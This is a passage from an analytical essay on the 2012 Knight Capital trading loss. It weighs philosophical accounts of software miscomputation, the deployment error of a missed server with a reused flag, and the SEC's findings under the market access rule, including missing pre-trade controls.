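The distinction matters in practice because spare machines protect a firm when one machine breaks, but not when they all share a flaw. Entropic Thoughts gives the example of two databases that each have a 20 percent chance of failing in a year. Multiplying the two figures suggests a 4 percent chance that both will fail, but the real chance is higher if the same bad command can fill both disks. Knight's staff made one decision that gave seven of its eight servers the problem the eighth already had.

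### The rollback as a command

The rollback is the best evidence for this view, because Knight's staff deliberately put seven of the eight servers back on the old program. The old program was on the eighth server because of an oversight, so it is hard to argue that Knight told that server to run it.

The seven servers did harm because they carried out the command to remove the new code. If a technical fault had blocked the removal, they would have continued to handle flagged orders correctly, and Knight would probably have lost less money.

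### What a computer can get wrong

The philosophical support for this view starts from Alan Turing's 1950 distinction between a machine that physically goes wrong and one that works properly but produces a wrong answer. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) developed it into a classification of errors in computer systems. An error of functioning is a physical fault, such as a memory chip that changes a stored digit. An error of design comes from somebody outside the machine, usually whoever specified or programmed it. Fresco and Primiero call both miscomputations but hold that the system itself can make only errors of functioning. Nobody has reported a physical fault in Knight's servers, so on this classification the errors there were made by people.

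In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) ask whether software can malfunction at all. They distinguish a type, a general design, from its tokens, the particular things made to that design. A car model is a type, and the car in somebody's garage is a token. For software, the type is the compiled program, and each installed copy is a token.

A token can malfunction in two ways, which they call dysfunction and misfunction. It dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or effectively than people can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with missing teeth dysfunctions because it sometimes fails to start the car when a normal motor of the same type would. A token misfunctions if it does its job but has a harmful side effect that normal tokens of its type lack and that gives people a reason not to use it. For example, a camera misfunctions if it takes good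 pictures but overheats and may burn its owner.

Floridi and colleagues then divide software development into levels, which they illustrate with a program that calculates factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). They do not discuss Knight, but the same levels apply to its router.

| Level | Factorial program | Knight's router |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Obtain the factorial of a whole number | Buy or sell the quantity in the parent order |
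| Function definition | Turn one whole number into another | Turn a parent order into child orders that add up to it |
| Algorithm design | Multiply the number by the factorial of the number below it, and return 1 for 0 | Add each trade to a running total and stop at the quantity ordered |
| Programming | Write these steps in a language such as C | Write the code and later change it, as Knight did in 2005 |
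| Physical implementation | Run the program on a machine with enough memory | Run the router on working servers |

Floridi and colleagues attribute errors at the physical level, which can affect a single machine, to the hardware. An error at any other level affects every copy of the program. They conclude that a software token, or individual copy, cannot dysfunction, because it cannot be less reliable than the other copies of its type unless the hardware is at fault.

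Suppose a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes a program that adds them. Given 3 and 4, every copy of the program returns 7 instead of 12. Floridi and colleagues argue that each copy should be judged by what its code specifies, which is addition, and that it adds perfectly. Badly designed software may in this sense work correctly "for the unintended design".

Floridi and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that a software token, meaning an individual copy of a program, cannot misfunction. In 2008 an update to the game EVE Online used a file called boot.ini, which was also the name of a file that Windows needed to start up. Several thousand computers would not start after installing the update. Every copy had the same flaw, so there were no normal copies for comparison, and Floridi and colleagues trace the error to the game's designers. Knight's reuse of the flag was a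 similar mistake, since it gave a new meaning to a signal that already had one elsewhere in the system.

Knight's router worked on seven servers and not on the eighth, which had a different version of the program. Floridi and colleagues point out that two versions may differ too much in design to count as the same algorithm. The eighth server therefore had a normal copy of the old router rather than a faulty copy of the new one, and so is not a counterexample to their argument. The rollback supports this, because the other seven servers also began to run Power Peg once they had the old version again.

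Floridi and colleagues allow that a type of software can misfunction in a loose sense, if a comparable type does the same job without the harmful side effect. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user takes certain steps, while a rival word processor does not. The old router arguably meets this test. It bought the shares that customers had ordered and then bought far more, whereas the pre-2005 version would have stopped. Floridi and colleagues doubt that this loose kind of misfunction is a genuine malfunction, because it always reduces to an error of design or specification. Someone who accepts their theory can still say that something was wrong with Power Peg.

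The theory is less helpful about responsibility. Floridi and colleagues hold that only the designer is responsible for what people call software malfunctions. At Knight, that would make the developers who moved the count in 2005 responsible, but not the operators who left the old program in use. Primiero, one of the theory's three authors, has since acknowledged that this conclusion is "to some extent, counterintuitive" (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025). *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, the paper in which he does so, also reports a challenge to the theory's assumption that engineers have complete control over their software.

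### Dewhurst's case against miscomputation

In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (2020), Dewhurst restates and extends an argument he first made in 2014 in reply to Fresco and Primiero. He treats a computer as a mechanism that transforms strings of digits according to rules, without understanding the rules or what the digits mean, and without access to its designer's intentions. He therefore judges it by the rules it was actually given, and concludes that a physically sound computer cannot fail to run its program correctly, even if the programmer wanted a different result.

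On the eighth server, a "yes" in the flag only determined which block of code ran, and nothing in the hardware connected that value with the staff's plans for August.

The five kinds of miscomputation listed by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini include those that result from incorrect programming and incorrect use. Dewhurst attributes both to people outside the mechanism, though he admits that counting incorrect use as a design error means stretching "designer" to include users. At Knight, the word would have to cover the technician who missed a server and the staff who ordered the rollback.

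In 2014 Dewhurst accepted that a hardware fault could cause a miscomputation, but by 2020 he had changed his mind. Suppose a component is meant to output "yes" only if both of its inputs are "yes", but it becomes too sensitive and outputs "yes" when either input is. Dewhurst agrees that the component has malfunctioned but denies that it is miscomputing, because it now follows a different rule, which its altered physical structure determines.

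The argument about Knight needs only the 2014 version, since there is no sign that any hardware broke. The later version is harder to accept because it implies that a computer can never compute wrongly.

Dewhurst also discusses an alternative from the philosopher Tucker, who separates a system's proper function from its actual function. The proper function is what the system is supposed to do, given its history or its designers' intentions, and the actual function is what its physical structure makes it do. For Tucker, a system miscomputes when the two differ. Power Peg was supposed to fill an order and stop, but it traded without limit.

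Dewhurst is willing to accept that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputations, but he wants to reserve the word "computation" for the actual function. He is therefore closer to the defect view than his paper's title suggests, because both sides can agree that Power Peg did not do what its developers had intended. He does not want to ban the word "miscomputation". His practical concern is that using one name for programming errors, manufacturing faults and broken components obscures the fact that they need different remedies.

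### A classroom argument about Knight

Tomas Petricek's *Miscomputation in software* discusses Knight directly, but in a dialogue between a teacher and students who represent different schools of programming. Their remarks are positions in a debate rather than Petricek's findings about the case.

A student called Beta proposes three classes of error. A slip is something like a typing error, made when both the idea and the way of coding it were right. A failure is a good idea coded poorly. A mistake is an error in thinking through the specification. Tau, who wants programmers to prove mathematically that their programs are correct, classifies the Knight case as a failure.

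Tau's label fits the 2005 change, which the teacher's summary of the case omits. Knight reasonably wanted to use the count elsewhere, but the code it wrote to do so broke Power Peg. The label does not fit the missed server, because the new function was a sound idea and its code worked on the other seven servers.

Beta's classes simplify a more technical scheme in Primiero's *A Taxonomy of Errors for Information Systems*, which distinguishes between choosing the wrong procedure for a goal and carrying out the right procedure incorrectly. Somebody who chooses the wrong procedure may still carry it out perfectly. This describes the eighth server quite well, since it ran Power Peg's code exactly as written, but Power Peg was the wrong function for the order. Primiero counts selecting a wrong rule as a kind of failure, so Tau's label is easier to defend on his scheme than on Beta's summary.

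Two other students question Beta's classes of error. Omega, a musician who writes code during performances, objects that the idea of a failure assumes software can always have a perfect and clear specification. An apparent failure may be a complicated situation that nobody considered when writing the specification. Alpha, who favours using tests to work out what a program should do, adds that if the tests are the specification, every error is either a slip or a mistake.

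According to a second-hand report, Knight deleted Power Peg's tests. If that is true, Alpha's point matters here, because if the tests were the specification, deleting them also removed the requirement to stop. But few people would accept that a firm can fix a defect by deleting the test that reveals it, and this counts against treating tests as the whole specification.

Tau is willing to say that programs cannot miscompute, but also accepts that "coding errors are a more general notion". This position allows a program to contain an error even if the machine running it makes none.

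### An argument that fits every bug

The main objection to this view is that it applies to almost every software bug. In *the nature of computational error*, a message to a mailing list on the history of computing, Kirschenbaum (2020) suggested that modern computers rarely make true mathematical mistakes, citing the Pentium processor of the early 1990s as the notorious exception. In his view, most bugs are code reaching a "perfectly correct logical outcome" that happens to harm users or other parts of the system.

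Entropic Thoughts applies this reasoning to ten cases, including Knight, in a post that finds the software did what it was designed to do in every one. The other cases include the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed patients with massive overdoses; the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost because one module used pounds of force while the rest used newtons; and the CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024.

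If the machine carried out what it was given in all these accidents, that description does not distinguish Knight's from the others. A program that adds up its purchases incorrectly and one that buys exactly what a manager unwisely ordered have both carried out their code. The first case calls for correcting the code and the second for talking to the manager, so calling both faithful execution does not help tell them apart.

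Part of the problem is the word "designed". People normally use it for something somebody chose, but Entropic Thoughts also applies it to unwanted "emergent features" that arise when parts of a system interact. Floridi and colleagues stretch the word similarly when they speak of an unintended design. In this sense, Knight designed Power Peg to trade without limit, even though the SEC found that the firm had disabled the count by accident in 2005. It would be clearer to say that the code ran as written.

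The broad claim is useful because it directs attention away from broken parts. Entropic Thoughts argues that engineers who look only for components that might fail will overlook accidents in which nothing fails. But this doesn't help settle the dispute over Knight, which was never about broken parts.

### What Knight's operators knowingly chose

The objection does not apply to the narrower claim that a system carries out its operators' instruction only if it does something they knowingly selected. The operators do not have to foresee every result, but they must know which program or function their choice will start.

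This test is stricter than faithful execution because an accidental command fails it. A manager who orders 10,000 shares and later regrets it has given an instruction, but a clerk who types an extra zero has not knowingly chosen the larger quantity. The test also excludes a program that adds incorrectly, so not every bug counts as an instruction.

Knight chose the flag to call the new RLP code, and the seven updated servers carried out that instruction. On the eighth server, the same flag called Power Peg, the function Knight meant to replace. Whoever reused the flag may well have known what it used to do, but knowing that is different from choosing to start Power Peg in 2012.

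In Petricek's dialogue, a student, Epsilon, suggests that Knight should have introduced a new kind of message instead of reusing the flag. A server with the old program could not have handled the new message, so it would have crashed and restarted while the updated servers carried on. Reusing the flag removed that protection because the old program already had a response to the flag.

Knight meant to update all eight servers, so nobody selected the old program for the eighth. If Knight had decided to keep the old version on one server for another week, as a firm might do to compare two versions, that server would have been running a program its operators had chosen. Knight did decide in 2003 to leave Power Peg's code in place, but by then it had stopped using the function, so this was not a decision to run it. The narrower claim therefore does not cover the runaway orders that the eighth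 server sent before the rollback.

Knight's staff chose to remove the new code from the seven servers and must have known that this would restore the old version. To that extent, the servers carried out an instruction. But the staff were trying to stop the unwanted orders, so they can hardly have known that flagged orders would now start Power Peg on those servers too. They therefore did not knowingly choose the function that would handle those orders.

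The earlier example of the router that reads quantities in lots of 100 shows the difference. Suppose one server still has that router, and a manager sees far too many shares being bought. The manager blames the latest update and puts the old router back on every server, but the order-entry screen still sends quantities in single shares. Every order for 1,000 shares now becomes a purchase of 100,000, which the manager did not choose by choosing the old router.

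Even an operator who deliberately started Power Peg would have expected it to stop once it had filled an order, so they would not have been choosing to trade without limit.

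## The view that deployment and configuration errors are a separate kind

The third view holds that the missed copy was an error about which program ran on which machine, with which settings and alongside which other programs. It distinguishes this from a flaw in the code as written and from an instruction anyone gave, because no line of code put the old program on the eighth server and nobody at Knight chose to have that server run Power Peg on 1 August.

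An engineer would have had to check the servers to learn that one still had the old version of the router, even after reading every line of both versions. But a careful reader of Power Peg's code could have found the broken count in any copy, even one that never traded.

Knight had made a purer error of this kind ten months earlier. The SEC found that Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery rehearsal in October 2011, and that one of its market-making desks mistakenly kept using the data when trading began on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million on the resulting automated quotes. The SEC mentions no flaw in the code that calculated them.

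The SEC mixes the categories in its account of August 2012. In one sentence, it says the warning e-mails were caused by "the code deployment failure" and were an opportunity to fix "the coding issue".

### Two assumptions about software

Treating deployment and configuration errors as a separate kind conflicts with the theory of Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, which attributes every software failure to design unless the hardware is at fault. De Haas and Houkes (2025) argue in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that this theory rests on two presuppositions. The first, "complete control", is that software engineers fully determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write. The second, "self-containedness", is that software is a closed unit which needs nothing else to determine that behaviour.

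If both were true, a wrong result on sound hardware could come only from the design, and the engineers would be responsible for it. They would then have more extensive responsibilities than the makers of other products. De Haas and Houkes find the same assumptions throughout the literature on software engineering, but argue that current practice makes both untenable.

They give two reasons. Software has become too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault, so engineers cannot have complete control. Many people also now help create and run software, so a program's performance can vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error.

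Complexity explains little about Knight, because one test order in 2005 might have exposed the broken count. The second reason fits much better. The developers of the RLP code decided what it would do with an order, but a technician determined which servers received it. Other people's decisions in 2003 and 2005 determined what the flag would start on a server without the new code. On the day of the loss, the staff who removed the new code had full control of seven servers but evidently did not know what the flag would do there.

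Self-containedness is harder to test. The eighth server had the same old program on 31 July and 1 August, and there is no sign that its hardware changed. Nobody has reported any trouble with it on the first day, but on the second it began trading without limit. The change came from outside the server, when the RLP opened and customers' flagged orders began to arrive.

A defender of the design-error theory can reply that the program would have treated a flagged order the same way on both days, and that only the input was new. This is correct, but it supports only part of the assumption. The program determined what the server would do with each possible order, but not which orders would arrive or what their senders would mean by the flag, and whether the result was right or wrong depended on those too.

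Knight is still not a clear example of failure without design error, since Power Peg had a defect and somebody had decided to reuse its flag. It would be a clearer one if Knight had used a new flag for the RLP and the old router had skipped any flag it did not recognise, as many programs do. The eighth server would then have bought the customer's 1,000 shares in the ordinary way. Every program would have met its specification and all the hardware would have worked, but the customer's order would not have gone through the RLP as Knight had promised.

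De Haas and Houkes do not offer a new rule for assigning blame. *Publication* (2025), a page on the website of their project Understanding Software, states that the questions of what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it generally have no single, clear answer. At Knight, an engineer in 2005 could have foreseen that moving the count might break Power Peg, and one in 2012 could have foreseen the danger of a half-finished update. No source shows that any one person knew about the broken count, the reused flag and the missed server before the market opened.

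Some engineers also doubt that coding mistakes explain most failures. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Michael Jackson of the Open University accepts that some failures come from programming errors "in the narrowest sense", meaning that a program does not satisfy its formal specification. He argues that most have other causes, but he looks for them within the wider problem of software engineering. On his account, failing to copy code to a server need not be a programming error, but software engineers would still have to plan for it.

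### Where the missed server belongs among faults

Avižienis and colleagues, whose classification supplied the chain of fault, error and failure, sort faults into three overlapping groups. Development faults arise while people build or change a system, physical faults affect hardware, and interaction faults come from outside the system while it is in use. They place configuration faults, such as wrong settings for security or storage, in the interaction group.

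They call the mistake a reconfiguration fault if it happens during a change to a running system, and their example is introducing a new software version on a network server. Knight's update was this sort of change, because its staff installed the RLP code over several days while SMARS was in regular use. The main events at Knight fall into these classes as follows.

| Event | Stage | Mistake or deliberate choice |
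|---|---|---|
| Moving the count, 2005 | Development | Mistake |
| Reusing the flag, 2012 | Development | Probably deliberate, with a danger nobody recognised |
| Missing the eighth server, July 2012 | Operation | Mistake, by omission |
| Removing the new code, 1 August 2012 | Operation | Deliberate, to deal with an unforeseen situation |

The last row almost exactly matches a type that Avižienis and colleagues describe, in which an operator trying to overcome an unforeseen situation deliberately takes an action that turns out to be a fault. Knight's decision to roll back and its oversight in missing a server are therefore both operational faults.

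The classification only partly supports the third view, however. Avižienis and colleagues count all modification of a system in use as maintenance and treat maintenance as a form of development. Under their definitions, installing the RLP code was part of a development process, even though they would class a mistake made during the installation as operational.

Whether the technician's omission was an external fault also depends on what counts as the system. Avižienis and colleagues call interaction faults external because administrators belong to the system's environment. That fits if the system is SMARS, but if it is Knight's whole trading operation, including the staff who looked after the servers, the omission happened inside it. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about system boundaries makes these concepts surprisingly difficult to define.

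### How often configuration goes wrong

Configuration errors are common enough to deserve separate study. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) reports that they accounted for 27 percent of technical support cases at one major US storage company. The paper also cites research on Hadoop, software that spreads data processing across many machines, which found that misconfigurations were the dominant cause of failures, measured by either customer cases or support time.

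Damage from a misconfiguration can spread well beyond one customer. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* cites one at Microsoft that cut off western European customers of its Azure cloud service for more than two hours, and another at Amazon in 2011 that affected numerous internet services.

These figures have limited bearing on Knight. The 27 percent is a share of support cases, which begin when a customer asks for help, and not of all failures. The storage company's customers were also setting up another firm's product, whereas Knight's developers and operators worked for the same firm and could have asked each other what a flag did. The type of error also differs. A typical misconfiguration is a wrong value for a setting, such as a file path or a memory limit, while Knight's eighth server was a case of mismatched versions, which is less common.

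Some configuration errors appear as soon as a program starts, but others stay hidden until the program first uses the setting, which may be long after the people who made the change have stopped watching. Operators often test a change by starting the system and giving it a little ordinary work. The eighth server would have passed such a test on any day before 1 August, because the old router could still handle unflagged orders.

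### One flag with two meanings

Knight's reuse of the flag made a missed copy much more dangerous. On each server, both the version of the router and the value of the flag on an incoming order could vary. The SEC does not describe how SMARS handled unflagged orders, but both versions presumably filled them in the usual way.

| | Flag "no" | Flag "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| **Old router** | Ordinary handling, which stops when the order is full | Power Peg, which does not stop |
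| **New router** | Ordinary handling, which stops when the order is full | RLP code, which stops when the order is full |

Three of the four combinations of router and flag value are safe. Before the update, Knight's servers used the old router with the flag at "no". After a complete update, they would have used the new router with the flag at either value. The fourth combination, the old router with the flag at "yes", could arise only if flagged orders began before the update was complete, so a developer who checked the system as it was and as planned would never have encountered it.

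Knight planned a safe order, in which it would delete Power Peg from every server before the RLP opened so that "yes" could no longer start it. The SEC's findings do not suggest that anything made the opening wait for the deletion. The RLP opened on its scheduled date whether or not the eighth server was ready.

To reverse the update safely, Knight would have had to undo the steps in reverse order, clearing the flag before removing the new code. The rollback removed the code without clearing the flag, which moved seven servers from the bottom right of the table to the top right. Clearing the flag on new orders would have moved all eight servers to the left-hand column, including the one where the trouble started. It would probably not have stopped the orders Power Peg was already processing, so Knight would still have had to halt those.

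A short trial could easily have missed the mismatch. Suppose SMARS sends each flagged order to one of the eight servers at random. The chance that *k* orders all avoid the old router is then (7/8)^*k*, which is 88 percent for one order, 77 percent for two, and below one percent for 35. On this assumption, a morning of real orders was almost certain to reach the old router.

Programmers now commonly use switches called feature flags to turn a function on or off without installing a new version. Operators usually control these flags through the program's settings. But Knight's flag was sent with each order as a message between programs, so both programs had to interpret it the same way.

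### Three ways to expose the mismatch

A student in *Miscomputation in software* proposes that Knight could have given the RLP its own message, so that the old router would crash instead of starting Power Peg. The idea comes from Erlang, a programming language used for telephone systems that run for years and receive updates while running. In Erlang systems, a separate supervisor program restarts whatever has crashed.

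The crash would have been better, because a stopped server buys no shares. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish halt failures, in which a system stops, from erratic failures, or "babbling", in which it keeps delivering wrong output. A new message could have turned Knight's erratic failure into a halt failure. But restarting the eighth server would not have updated it, so it would have crashed again at the next RLP order. Another server would have had to take over its work. The method also requires the old program to refuse unknown messages. If it had ignored them, customers would have missed the RLP, and Knight might not have noticed.

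The work involved may have discouraged Knight from creating a new message. If the second-hand report that every yes/no position in Knight's messages was taken is right, adding another would have meant changing the message format and every program that read it.

A version check could have worked before the first order arrived. Each server would report which version of the router it had, and a separate program would compare the answers with the version Knight had approved for that day:

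```
BEFORE THE MARKET OPENS (illustrative)

for each of the eight servers:
    if installed version is not the approved version:
        keep the server out of trading
        alert the operators
```

Seven servers would have passed the check, and the eighth would have stayed out of trading. The check has to run outside the new router. If Knight had built it only into the RLP code, the eighth server would not have run it, because that server never received the code.

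The third remedy was to remove Power Peg in a separate, earlier update. Knight removed it in the same update that gave the flag its new use, so the eighth server, which missed that update, still had the old function when the flag came back into use. If Knight had removed Power Peg months earlier, the flag would have had nothing dangerous to start on a server that missed the July update.

If a technician has a one percent chance of missing any given server during an update, the chance of missing at least one of eight servers in a single combined update is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7 percent. With two separate updates, Power Peg remains only on a server the technician misses both times, and the chance of at least one such server is about 0.08 percent. This assumes that the two omissions are unrelated. If the same server is missing from the technician's list each time, the second update adds no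 protection.

### Whether the error returns to design

These remedies are also an argument against treating deployment errors as a separate kind. A robust router would have rejected a flag whose meaning had changed, or would not have traded at all with an outdated version. Knight's router did neither, so a critic can say that the real error was in its design and that the technician merely exposed it. Avižienis and colleagues lend this some support with their point that operating mistakes usually need an earlier internal fault.

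The critic is right that giving the old flag a new meaning was a design decision, and that it made an incomplete update far more dangerous than it had to be. Anyone who calls the whole loss a deployment error has to explain why this decision does not count.

The argument goes too far if it treats the missed copy itself as a design error. Nobody has produced a specification that required SMARS to detect an incomplete update. Such a requirement would have been wise, but a program can lack a useful safeguard and still do what its developers specified. A critic who calls the missing safeguard a defect is assuming that it was required.

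The critic's reasoning would also make the 2005 coding mistake a deployment error. A careful operator would have tested every function that a flag could start before putting a server into live trading, and that test would have caught the broken count. Since the same reasoning can classify either kind of error as the other, the fact that a precaution could have caught an error does not show which kind it is.

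Classifying the error by how it could be fixed gives no single answer either. In *Miscomputation in software*, the student Beta applies this test when Google Translate renders "Russia" as "Mordor". Beta would call the error a mistake in the program if Google had to change its algorithm, but not if the training data was at fault and counts as an input. Another student finds it strange that the nature of an error should depend on how somebody later repairs it. Knight could have prevented the runaway orders with any one of three fixes: repairing the code to restore the count, changing the design to use a new flag, or correcting the deployment by copying the file to the eighth server.

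The distinction still helps people find errors. A programmer searching the new RLP code for a bug on the morning of 1 August would have found nothing to explain the surplus orders. Comparing the versions on the eight servers would have revealed the mismatch immediately, but not why Power Peg could no longer stop.

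## The view that missing controls matter more than the kind of error

Knight could have stopped the runaway orders on 1 August without finding either the outdated server or the broken count. A check between SMARS and the exchanges would only have had to compare the number of shares in each parent order with the number SMARS had sent out. If the parent order was for 1,000 shares, the eleventh child order for 100 shares would have failed that check, whatever had caused it.

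```
BETWEEN SMARS AND THE EXCHANGES (illustrative)

for each child order:
    total = shares already traded
            + shares in open child orders
            + shares in this child order
    if total is more than the parent order:
        block the child order
        halt the router and alert the operators
```

The SEC assumed that trading systems sometimes go wrong, and it found Knight in breach for lacking checks like this to contain the harm. When the SEC announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, head of its Market Abuse Unit, said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and "what safety nets are in place to limit the harm it could cause". The SEC wrote in its order that, without controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

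### What the market access rule requires

The legal basis was Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to exchanges, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. The SEC calls these brokers gatekeepers, and they are the last party that can stop a valid but unwanted order.

A broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its access to the market. Under that standard a firm can breach the rule without losing any money, and a firm with sensible controls can suffer a loss without a breach. The rule also has specific requirements, and the SEC found that Knight had fallen short on each of these:

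| Requirement | Finding at Knight |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would take the firm or a customer over a pre-set credit or capital limit | No automatic link between firm-wide limits and the sending of orders |
| Block erroneous orders | No adequate check on orders leaving SMARS |
| Manage the other risks of market access | No written procedure for deploying code to SMARS, and no supervisory procedures for handling incidents |
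| Keep a written description of the controls | A description that was incomplete and partly inaccurate |
| Review the controls regularly | Reviews that did not consider a malfunction in SMARS |
| Have the chief executive certify every year that the controls comply | A certificate that mentioned only "processes" to comply |

Under the rule, a broker identifies erroneous orders by features it can observe before sending them. The orders may have an abnormal price or size, exceed a limit over a short period, or look like duplicates. The broker does not have to know whether a programmer, a technician or a customer made the mistake.

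### The checks before and after SMARS

Knight had checks against erroneous orders in three systems that handled orders before they reached its router, SMARS. These could have caught a customer's order for an absurd quantity, but the 212 orders that arrived on 1 August had nothing wrong with them. The problem began inside SMARS, after the last of these checks.

SMARS had one relevant control, a price cap. It stopped the router from buying at more than 9.5 percent above the best offer, or selling at more than 9.5 percent below the best bid, based on quotes when the parent order arrived. The cap did not apply to opening-auction orders that Knight received before the open, and the SEC describes the 212 orders that way. Even if the cap had applied, Power Peg could have traded without limit in any stock whose price moved by less than 9.5 percent.

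A limit on the size of each order would not have helped, because Power Peg's child orders were mostly for about 100 shares. Knight needed a control that added the orders up. The SEC gave the example of comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and also found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when the router itself behaved abnormally.

The surplus shares did show up elsewhere in Knight's systems, in the firm's 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that the systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. Every share that Power Peg bought after filling an order fell into this category. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position (its long and short positions added together), but nothing stopped the firm's orders when the account exceeded it.

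If Power Peg built up its $6.65 billion of positions at a steady rate, it added about $2.5 million a second, and the account would have passed its limit within the first second of trading. Even a control that took a minute to act would have left Knight with positions of about $150 million. If Knight had lost the same share of those positions as it did on the day, it would have lost about $10 million. The loss would probably have been less, since smaller positions are easier to sell without moving the price.

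Knight relied on people watching a program called PMON, which displayed positions after trades were made. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not show the limits, so a viewer had to know each account's limit to recognise that Knight had exceeded it. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports on the morning of the loss were inaccurate. Senior staff saw the 33 Account growing at the open but could not tell why.

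Knight had precautions in other parts of the firm that it had not extended to SMARS. The SEC mentions in a footnote that one Knight trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a profit-and-loss limit. Other groups had written procedures for developing and deploying code, but the staff responsible for SMARS had none.

### Reviews that checked whether controls existed

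Knight had examined its controls before the rule took effect in July 2011 and concluded that they complied. According to the SEC, the assessment consisted largely of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. That method could not identify missing controls. The assessment also did not address PMON's inability to block orders even when it worked as intended.

Later reviews had a similar weakness. Staff disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate a control or only confirm that it existed. One procedure was supposed to test whether the controls were reasonable, but it did not cover firm-wide capital limits or checks for duplicate orders, two of the controls that could have stopped Power Peg.

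The other breaches concern paperwork and were less directly connected to the loss. Knight's written description of its controls left out a market-making desk until July 2012, a year after the rule took effect. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had processes to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed, and that he believed he was certifying compliance. A correctly worded certificate would not have stopped any orders, but the work needed to justify it might have revealed the gaps in the controls.

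Knight could fairly have complained that the market access rule's specific requirements do not mention software deployment or retired code. The SEC brought those failures under the general duty to manage the risks of market access. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so other brokers had to learn from this order what it covered. It also noted that several of the findings resembled requirements in Regulation SCI, a separate set of rules on critical market systems that the SEC had proposed in March 2013 but not yet adopted. The complaint is weaker against the findings on capital limits and erroneous orders, which the market access rule explicitly covers.

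### The SEC's words for the error

The SEC's charges did not depend on the kind of error, so it had no need to settle on one, and its terms vary. It calls Power Peg "defective" and blames a deployment failure for the warning e-mails, but it also refers to a "software issue", an "operational failure" and Knight's "unintended orders". It faults Knight for lacking controls against software malfunctions "that can result from code development and deployment", a phrase that groups the 2005 coding change with the missed server.

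The SEC's order applies the word "defective" to both Power Peg and the chief executive's certificate. In both cases it seems to mean only that something lacked what it should have had, so the word adds little to the case for the defect view.

Lawyers who summarised the order used their own labels for the error. Seward & Kissel, in *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*, blames a "coding error", while WilmerHale says the router contained "discontinued and therefore incorrect code". That phrase implies that the code was wrong because it was out of date, and it leaves out the broken count.

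### A "willful" violation that nobody intended

The SEC also found that Knight had violated the rules "willfully", even though the loss was accidental. In a footnote, the SEC explained that the term requires only that the person with the legal duty "knows what he is doing", not that he knows the conduct breaks a rule. The SEC took this reading from *Wonsover v. SEC*, a 2000 federal appeals court decision.

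This meaning fits the missing controls fairly well. Knight's staff knew they were running SMARS, and they had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them good enough. They were mistaken about the rule, but on the SEC's reading such a mistake is no defence.

This view is harder to apply to short sales. Regulation SHO requires a broker to mark every sale as long or short, depending on whether the seller owns the shares. Before a short sale, the broker must also borrow the shares or have good reason to believe it can. Many of the orders SMARS sent on 1 August were short sales marked as long, and Knight had made no arrangements to borrow the shares. SMARS had probably kept the long marking from customers' ordinary sell orders and continued selling after the customers' shares had run out.

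Nobody at Knight knew that these short sales were taking place or that they were mismarked. The SEC still called the violations willful, without explaining how the definition of willful applied to them. It most likely meant that Knight knowingly operated an automated router in the market and was responsible for whatever orders the router sent.

If so, the finding does not support the view that SMARS was carrying out its operators' instructions. Knight did not choose to sell short in dozens of stocks, although it did choose to run SMARS on 1 August.

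Citadel Securities had the same problem with short sales. Bloomberg's *Goldman, Citadel Securities Pay SEC Millions Over Trade Labeling* reports that the firm agreed to pay $7 million in a 2023 settlement with the SEC, which said a coding error had caused the firm to label short sales as long and long sales as short.

### The penalty and the consultant

Knight's $12 million penalty was about 2.6 percent of its loss. The SEC also censured the firm and ordered it not to violate the rules again. The SEC took into account Knight's cooperation and the repairs it had already made.

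The consultant's review may have been the more demanding part of the settlement. Knight had to pay an independent consultant to examine how it developed software for all its critical systems, deployed code, controlled its order routers, linked capital limits to orders and responded to incidents. Knight could propose alternatives to the consultant's recommendations, but had to adopt the recommendations if the two could not agree. The consultant then had to certify the changes and later check how Knight was applying them. To protect the consultant's independence, the SEC barred Knight from dismissing the consultant without SEC staff approval and from hiring the consultant for other work during the engagement or for two years afterward.

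The review covered coding, deployment, the configuration of limits and how staff behaved in a crisis, so it was broad enough to address the loss whichever of the competing explanations is correct.

### Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch

Knight's case was the SEC's first under the market access rule. Two later cases, against Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, began with different kinds of error, so they offer a rough test of whether the kind of error mattered.

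Goldman's case began with a configuration error. The bank kept its own possible options trades, which it called axes, in a system that tried to match them with customers' orders. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* explains that an axe was supposed to stay there unless it found a match. On 20 August 2013, after Goldman had introduced new matching software, the error turned axes into live orders and priced each at $1. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to exchanges in less than an hour, and that about 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the open.

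Goldman faced a possible loss of $500 million but lost about $38 million, according to SEC Actions, because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. A uniform price of $1 was plainly wrong for many of the options. Knight did not get similar relief because most of its trades took place near the market price.

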